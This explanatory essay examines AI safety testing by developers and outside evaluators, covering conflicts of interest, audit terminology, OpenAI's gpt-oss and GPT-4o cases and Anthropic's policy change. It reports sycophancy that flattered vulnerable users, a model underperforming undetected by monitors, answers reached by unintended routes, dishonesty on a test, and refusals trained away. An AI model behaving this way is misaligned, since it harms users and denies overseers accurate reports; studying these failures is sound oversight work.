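# Can AI developers test their own systems for safety? Conflicts of interest, hired outside testers and specialist risks

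## The claim that only developers test AI safety, and what it could mean

AI safety testing examines what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave and whether the protections around it work, ideally before the public can use it. General-purpose models are those that people can put to many uses their makers did not choose in advance. For the most capable of these, the developer, which is the company that trains the model, does most of the testing and also decides whether to release the model. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three also bring in outsiders, from biologists to government institutes.

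Critics sometimes say that only developers test AI safety. Hatheway's opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) comes close to this claim. She complains that companies under pressure to ship judge the safety of their own products, and that most people with the skill to evaluate the strongest models work for the firms that build them. But she also describes METR, a non-profit that tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, so she can hardly mean that only developers test models. The claim could mean any of four things, and each takes different evidence to settle.

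### Four versions of the claim

*Only developers run safety tests.* This version is the easiest to check, because a single test run by an outsider would refute it. Evidence of such a test could appear in the reports that outside testers publish or in system cards, where developers describe the tests they did on a model at release. Being named in a system card doesn't prove that an outsider ran a test, though. They may have designed an experiment, operated the model and scored the answers, or they may only have read the developer's results and commented on them.

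*Only developers are able to run the important tests.* OpenAI has made a limited version of this argument. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training it further. It ran the experiments in-house and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the work needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". OpenAI says it changed the experiments in response to the reviewers' comments, but the reviewers did not repeat the experiments.

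Hatheway adds that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Those figures don't settle much, because many private owners train no leading model and a PhD in the private sector may well work for an evaluation company. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, says that outside assessment may help most in highly specialised or classified areas, where the developer may lack the data or expertise. To settle the question, one has to examine what each test requires and separate a lack of access from a lack of skill, because a developer can grant access.

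*Only developers decide what is tested, by whom, and what is published.* A list of outside tests is almost no help in judging this. The evidence is in contracts, including their publication clauses, the dates on which testers received a model, and testers' disclosures about their working conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several co-authors work at organisations that test models for developers, including METR and Apollo Research. They presumably know such contracts well, but their field would also grow if companies bought more audits.

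Evaluators can contribute to a safety test without controlling it. Government institutes from several countries took part in a joint test of AI agents in 2025, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They distinguish authority over a test's design (the harms, tasks and scoring) from authority over the infrastructure it depends on (computing power, data, funding and access to the model). In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and they did the coding themselves, but the distinction applies just as well to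 a contract between OpenAI and a testing firm in California.

*Nobody is obliged to let outsiders test.* Whether this is true depends on the law in a given place at a given date. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that no law mandated outside evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. That statement needs to be checked against the statutes, including those of individual American states. The wording of a duty also matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not specify what that means in practice, which leaves developers considerable discretion.

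The four answers can differ. If a developer invited fifty outside groups to test a model, but chose every group and approved everything they published, the claim about control would still be true.

### What counts as a test

An AI system is a model (the trained network) together with the instructions, tools and memory it uses and the filters that block some requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a test result depends on both the model and its "harness", the structure that lets it carry out a task. A model that can retry failed steps may finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler setup. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) in a simulated hacking exercise instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising.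 A tester who uses a poor setup or too few tokens can therefore wrongly report that a model is harmless. Part of OpenAI's remedy is to have evaluators run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool, which is sensible but also gives the developer some say in the method.

An evaluation is a structured test that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, for example a fixed set of virology problems with a scoring rule. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses, though finding none does not prove that none exist. OpenAI distinguishes red teaming from what it calls subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try scenarios from their own field and rate the model's help in a survey.

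An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a formal conclusion. The auditor may look at records and interview staff as well as test the model. Brundage and colleagues include verification in auditing, which means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power the developer used to train a model. Somebody who measures how well a model writes malicious code has evaluated the model but has not audited the developer, because she has not checked whether the developer follows its own safety rules.

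A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that outside assessors of its model o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Training continues after an early checkpoint, so a test result from it may no longer hold for the model that the public uses.

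A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Testers need it because when a chatbot refuses to discuss a pathogen, they can't tell whether it could have given dangerous information. Developers of closed models don't offer this version to the public, so an outsider who wants to test for dangerous knowledge this way has to ask the developer for it.

Most readers learn the results of this testing from the system card, which the developer writes. NPR notes that there can be little detail about how testers reached their results.

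### First, second and third party

Research on AI audits classifies testers by their relationship to the company being audited. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, first-party audits are done by a company's internal teams, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contractual relationship to the company. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues use the same categories in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024). They put the big consulting firms in the second group and researchers, journalists, regulators and campaign groups in the third. They warn that contractors may cater to their clients' interests, a danger they call "audit washing".

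Companies use the words differently. pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study of its product as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. OpenAI's usage is similar but less brazen. It described METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs to the Future of Life Institute as "independent third party labs". OpenAI says such assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, are offered payment (which some decline) and need its approval before they publish. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, the tester appears as "Supplier". OpenAI adds that payment never depends on the result, which removes the crudest form of pressure. But the work is still done under contract, which makes it second-party under the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?*

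The Frontier Model Forum uses the term even more broadly. Its "third-party assessments" include work that simply adds expertise or extra labor to a developer's own testing, though it acknowledges that such work has less to do with judging safety claims. It also says it has not tried to match its terms to other industries' definitions.

To be fair to the companies, sources define the terms for auditors differently. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the usual convention outside AI is that a consultant acting for a company does a first-party audit, a customer inspecting a supplier does a second-party audit, and a third-party auditor has no direct relationship with either of them. ISO (2025), the international standards body, draws the same line between first and second party in its draft guide to auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired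 auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for people the company did not hire. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a colleague from another team in the same company already counts as second-party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites as third-party work a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar by a non-profit that Facebook had engaged. The same hired consultant can therefore be first-, second- or third-party, depending on the source. Raji and colleagues conclude that people should look at the specific arrangements and worry less about the label.

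The contract is still a useful way to classify testers because people can check it. The table sorts the main kinds of tester this way.

| Tester | Tie to the developer | Party |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Employment | First |
| Hired consultants and individual specialists | Paid work, usually with a non-disclosure agreement | Second |
| Non-profit evaluators such as METR | An agreement that gives access to unreleased models, with or without payment | Second; third if they test a public product with no agreement |
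| Government institutes | Voluntary agreements, but no fee from the developer | Between second and third |
| Rival developers | An agreement between competitors, or none | Second with an agreement, third without |
| Uninvited researchers and journalists | None | Third |

Government institutes are hard to classify. Hartmann and colleagues count regulators as third parties, but Hatheway points out that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through voluntary agreements with developers. By contrast, a nursing home inspector can enter the building and read the files. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to health care and found that every one gave auditors some way to get confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to get it.

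Testing by rival developers raises another problem. *Who Audits the Auditors?* counts teams at Google and IBM that review other firms' AI products as second-party auditors. A competing AI developer would have skills and computing power that most outsiders lack, but it would also have a conflict of interest, meaning that it could gain or lose from the result. It might profit from a harsh finding, or go easy on a competitor that will test the tester's model next.

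Third-party testing also has drawbacks. Internal teams see the most of a system and can get problems fixed. Amazon, for example, dropped a hiring algorithm in 2018 after its own review found that it discriminated against women. But companies seldom publish what such teams find. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote *Who Audits the Auditors?*, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while third-party auditors make their findings public but have the least access to the system. ProPublica, a newsroom with no tie to the vendor, showed that software for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, but a newsroom can't test an unreleased model this way unless the developer gives it access.

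### Outside testing from 2022 to 2026

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged access to a developer's private information as a check on companies' reports about themselves. In 2022 OpenAI recruited outsiders to red team its image generator DALL-E 2, and starting with GPT-4 in 2023 it gave outside organisations early checkpoints to evaluate before release. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, which has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has shifted its focus to the science of measurement (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). By early 2025 OpenAI had a standing network of outside red teamers, partnerships with METR and Apollo Research, and public rewards for people who find security flaws (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026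 CAISI extended its testing agreements, which already covered OpenAI and Anthropic, to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, with which it also does other business, would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document's steps are voluntary, NPR reported, and it signalled no government regulation for now.

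## How a developer tests its own model

A developer tests a new model for safety in roughly seven steps, though companies take them in different orders and often go back a step. OpenAI has published enough about its routine for a reader to follow one model, GPT-6 Astra, through most of it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, together with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
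|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | The developer's safety policy, past incidents, ideas about who might do harm and how | A list of harms to test for |
| Building evaluations | That list, real conversations, questions from specialists | Tasks with a scoring rule |
| Drawing out full ability | The model, tools, computing power, sometimes extra training | A score close to the best the model can do |
| Expert spot checks | Free conversation between experienced staff and the model | Impressions and worrying examples |
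| Trial on a small share of users | A nearly finished model and live traffic | Ratings, preferences and usage figures |
| Comparison with a threshold | Scores and a written definition of dangerous capability | A risk level |
| Launch decision | All of this evidence, plus the planned safeguards | Release, delay or restricted release |

### From a list of risks to a launch

OpenAI's policy on severe harm, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, which covers a model's skill at AI research. OpenAI also tested Astra for everyday risks, such as how it responds to people who may harm themselves and how it treats users under 18. Developers don't test for harms they leave off the list, and it is easy to leave one off because they draw up the list from harms they have already seen or imagined.

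To test whether Astra handles sensitive requests safely, OpenAI collected difficult examples from real use, concentrating on cases where its existing models gave poor answers. It had adopted this kind of test because newer models scored close to the maximum on older tests, which could no longer show which model was better. However, OpenAI points out that the error rates on the new test don't represent error rates in ordinary use.

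Comparisons with earlier models can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. For one set of tests, OpenAI instructed attacker models to write jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's refusals) that would defeat past GPT models. Those GPT models do badly on such prompts, so part of Astra's lead over them comes from how OpenAI made the test. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This helps to show that Astra didn't just memorise the attacks, but it doesn't remove the earlier models' disadvantage.

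Developers also make plain mistakes. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a different sort of error. On a test of web research, Anthropic found 11 cases in which the model had reached the answer by an unintended route. When Anthropic blocked those routes and reran the problems, the model still solved five, and the overall score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent. Anthropic could make this small correction only because somebody had checked how the model got its answers.

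Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, takes a good setup and enough tokens. It can also take extra training or the removal of refusals, and testers who skip these steps may miss a danger. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that this happened largely under instruction, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a low score is weaker evidence when a model can underperform undetected. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

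Spot checks and user trials are supposed to catch what the fixed tests miss. Spot checks produce impressions, which are hard to weigh against test scores. Trials on a small share of users mostly measure what those users liked, and may miss rare harms. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra for a period before its own staff could widely use it as a coding agent. The company also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

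The developer reaches a verdict by comparing these results with a threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to meet the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI still launched it, but in response added encrypted checkpoints, stricter isolation and automatic monitoring of the model whenever it uses tools. In its July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had rated those models High, one level below Critical, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in self-improvement, and had matched the safeguards to the ratings.

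A vague threshold can lead honest people to different verdicts on the same scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, so it may be unclear where the threshold lies and who can call a halt. Developers also judge new models by comparing them with old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its case for the model on the claim that it is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risks Anthropic had already assessed. This saves work, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment may carry over to Opus 5.

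After testing, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Commercial pressure affects that decision, but even a team with no stake in the outcome would have to decide what to do when the test results look good but an experienced colleague is uneasy.

### What inside knowledge is worth

The strongest argument for in-house testing is that the developer's staff can run tests that outsiders would not know to run. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut the material from several biology datasets roughly in half to limit what the model would learn about dangerous subjects. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without the same cut, and found that the cut had no substantial effect. An outsider with access to both models could have compared their scores, but would have had no reason to without knowing about the cut.

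Staff also see how people use the model. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a study in which Anthropic looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in conversations with Claude. It appeared in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, both unusually high rates. Outside researchers can write artificial conversations on these topics, but they can't use them to measure how often sycophancy occurs in real ones.

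Another advantage is that a developer can test each checkpoint during training and repeat the tests at the end. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that GPT-5's final safety tests used the same version that the public received.

### The gpt-oss tests and their reviewers

OpenAI used these advantages before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Once people had downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, OpenAI could not withdraw it or add protections. The main danger was that someone would train the model to comply with harmful requests and give it dangerous skills.

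In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the role of an attacker retraining the company's own model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests brought refusals of such requests close to zero.

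They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material. This included laboratory procedures in which gpt-oss had to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

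OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. Its hacking scores were all below o3's, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews such evidence, concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach High.

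Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have missed the worst case. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also lacked the capacity to fine-tune the rival open models they used for comparison. Leaving those models without fine-tuning makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't help OpenAI's case for release.

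OpenAI did not have outsiders repeat the work because, it said, few of them have the infrastructure. That reason fits a little awkwardly with the study's assumption that an attacker outside OpenAI could have the infrastructure, the expertise and the millions of dollars, since a well-funded tester could have them too. OpenAI's own training software probably did give it an advantage, and it deliberately used that software to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do. But outsiders also lacked money and time.

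The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. SecureBio also worked with OpenAI to run four further biology tests on the fine-tuned model, which did about as well as o3 on average, but outsiders did not help with the fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent.

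As a result, OpenAI added training material on debugging laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill, made from procedures the model could not have seen online. The company replaced an outdated virology test, stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and separated wrong answers from refusals in its results. It also tried a stronger setup for the hacking tests, in which the model proposes several next moves and picks the best.

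OpenAI explained why it turned down three urgent recommendations. It declined to extend the pick-the-best approach to every test because it expected little gain. It also declined to calculate how far open models could fill in for closed models that refuse to answer, because closed models already answered most of the harmless stand-in questions in its tests. The third recommendation was to drop a test called ProtocolQA from its thresholds.

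The dispute over ProtocolQA mattered more than the other two. Each of its 108 questions describes a laboratory procedure with a serious mistake and the failed result, and the model must supply the fix. A reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory troubleshooting too imperfectly to count. But METR (2025) noted that ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Without it, the case that o3 and gpt-oss were below High would have looked much weaker. OpenAI kept the test, saying that it gave a unique signal. All the models OpenAI tested scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. The new debugging test strengthened the verdict, since o3 fell short of the expert threshold there too.

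METR's account also shows that the review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the elicitation or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea, or what might happen if a richer actor, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It understood OpenAI to say that it had adopted nine of them, but METR counts eight, perhaps because it considers one urgent request only partly met.

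That request was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides by a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds are, how it chose them or how the registration worked. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurements, but they could not check how OpenAI compared the results with its thresholds to reach a decision. When METR submitted its account for approval, OpenAI asked for one substantive cut in the passage about these criteria, the removal of a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

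### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Four months before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI's testing routine failed on a much more ordinary problem, sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure, which involved an update to GPT-4o, then the flagship model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already updated the model's personality and helpfulness five times. The new update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

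The results of the tests before launch were generally good. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users, and the model did well on them, including those about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users.

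None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of it for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

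OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a reported exchange in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

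The process first went wrong when OpenAI chose what to test. It knew about the risk of sycophancy and had a written rule against it, but had no evaluation for it that could stop a launch. A lack of resources can't explain this gap, because sycophancy was an old research topic and, as Georgetown Law points out, there were public test sets for it, including one from Anthropic. The user trial counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them, so a good result was almost guaranteed and told OpenAI little about whether the answers were good for people. When OpenAI decided to launch, it let that result outweigh the spot checks, which had come closest to working and had given the only warning.

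Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds OpenAI's decision easy to understand. He estimates that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them looked strong, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling. He reports that many respected people in the field believe OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. He disagrees and calls it a simple training and evaluation error, partly because the people he talks to who train model behaviour aren't thinking about user retention. They might be reluctant to admit it if they were, but OpenAI's account makes sense without a hidden motive.

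OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to spot checks. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also planned an early trial with volunteers for some launches and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

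Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also still wanted to know who had approved the launch. Astra's system card gives some later evidence of change, though this too comes from OpenAI. In April 2025, emotional reliance was a research topic and not part of the launch process. It is now one of six categories in the company's tests for users under 18. Astra also went through alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. The results could have blocked its use even inside OpenAI.

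## How commercial interest can bend a developer's own tests

A conflict of interest can bias a safety test even if everyone involved is honest. OpenAI let good user ratings outweigh its testers' unease about GPT-4o. That didn't require anyone to hide a result, because the decision rested on whether the evidence was good enough, and the people judging it worked for the company that wanted to launch.

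### When more testing pays

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests and is considering another month of them. The extra month costs c, mostly because the launch is late. It has a chance p of averting a harm of size L. If the harm happened, the developer would bear only a share s of it, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and everyone else would bear the rest. A developer that looks only at its own money will keep testing if

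p × L × s > c

Society bears the whole harm, so the extra month is worthwhile for society if p × L > c. In an example with invented numbers, p is 2 percent, L is $5 billion, s is 10 percent and c is $50 million.

| Who is deciding | Expected harm averted | Cost of delay | Keep testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 million | $50 million | No |
| Society | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

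With these values for the harm, the share and the cost, the developer would want the extra month only if p were above 10 percent, while society would want it if p were above 1 percent. If p is between 1 and 10 percent, even honest people who agree on every number will stop testing too early from the public's point of view. The problem is worse in practice because nobody knows p. If the true chance is 12 percent and a team facing a deadline guesses 8, it will skip a test that was worth running even for the company.

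The example assumes that society loses as much from a delay as the developer does, which is unlikely. When a customer goes to a rival during the delay, the developer loses a sale but society loses little. But a delay also keeps a useful product from people who would have gained more from it than they paid. The share s isn't fixed either. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its share shrinks as a harm grows beyond that value, and it could be tiny for the catastrophes that developers' safety policies describe. Founders and staff may still care about such harms for non-financial reasons.

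### Where the pressure gets in

In their memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that a developer faces this conflict whether it is building a test, running it or interpreting the result. They think the danger depends partly on how serious the risk is and whether an outsider can verify the result.

A developer can decide that a new version of a model needs no new tests. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a possible case at Google. The article draws on the work of The Midas Project, an advocacy group that looks for broken safety promises, so its selection of cases is one-sided. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google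 promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, but also that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. Google may well have done the further evaluations, but outsiders had no evidence of them beyond the spokesperson's statement.

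Commercial interest can also affect how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. A safety team that stops early gets a lower score, which usually allows the launch to go ahead. Companies don't have this reason to stop early on the coding tests they report in launch announcements, because they want those scores to be high. Developers could also cheat deliberately. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which people trained or prompted models to hide particular abilities, though Gallagher gives no example of a developer doing this. The incentives are mixed for hacking skill, because companies sell it to people who defend networks and so have a reason to show it off.

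Where a developer sets a threshold matters as much as the score. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a policy under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model meant for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 percent of the time. The model could have landed just under the limit by luck, or xAI could have worked on it until it passed. Either way, xAI had chosen a limit that allows a model to lie on nearly half of the test.

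Ambiguous results and rules give commercial interest even more room to influence a developer's tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said its policy was worded ambiguously and was meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. OpenAI was therefore requiring less protection on the basis of an ability it couldn't measure well. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body had the power to settle the question before launch.

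### What companies publish about their promises

Lastly, commercial interest can affect what developers publish, which one study has examined systematically. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external red teaming, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

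The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Apple signed about a year after the leading developers, so it had less time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered every risk named in the commitments, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. OpenAI got no point for reporting its models' limitations, despite its high score overall. This is roughly what one would expect if companies publish what helps them sell, though 15 of the 16 also listed uses for which their models were not suitable, which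 fits that explanation less well.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep any of the others, write nothing about it and score zero. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and some of them may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. (Wang and colleagues give the average on this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 percent. Only 17 fits their other figures, since the five remaining companies each earned at most two-thirds of the points, which limits the average across all 16 to about 21 percent.) The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The study has no comparison group of developers with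 nothing to sell, so it can't prove that commercial interest caused the gaps. Still, nearly half of the indicators had no support in the companies' own documents.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known attempt by a developer to bind itself. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance in biology that could help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready or stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the change in softer terms, as replacing hard commitments with public goals on which it would grade its own progress.

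Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous and came after more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

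Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that, as Anthropic prepared for the next level of safeguards, its risk assessment seemed to be under "distortive pressure". Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. A strict rule can thus make honest testing harder, because a bad result has more serious consequences for the developer.

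Insiders rarely describe this pressure so openly, and Karnofsky worked at a company known for caution. He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He was also defending a change he had pushed for, and distorted incentives were a good argument for it.

Anthropic's conduct before the change supports him up to a point. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It chose caution despite the doubt, and more than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, whereas Karnofsky thought the next level might require a pause of several years. Anthropic was cautious while the burden was reasonable, and it rewrote the rule before the burden became extreme. A company following the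 inequality would behave this way, but so would one that sincerely believed, as Karnofsky does, that a lone pause would not make the world safer.

Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people who acted on its earlier commitments. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Gallagher also complains that, shortly before California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it, which left the detailed promises outside the law's reach.

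### Drug trials and the Boeing 737 MAX

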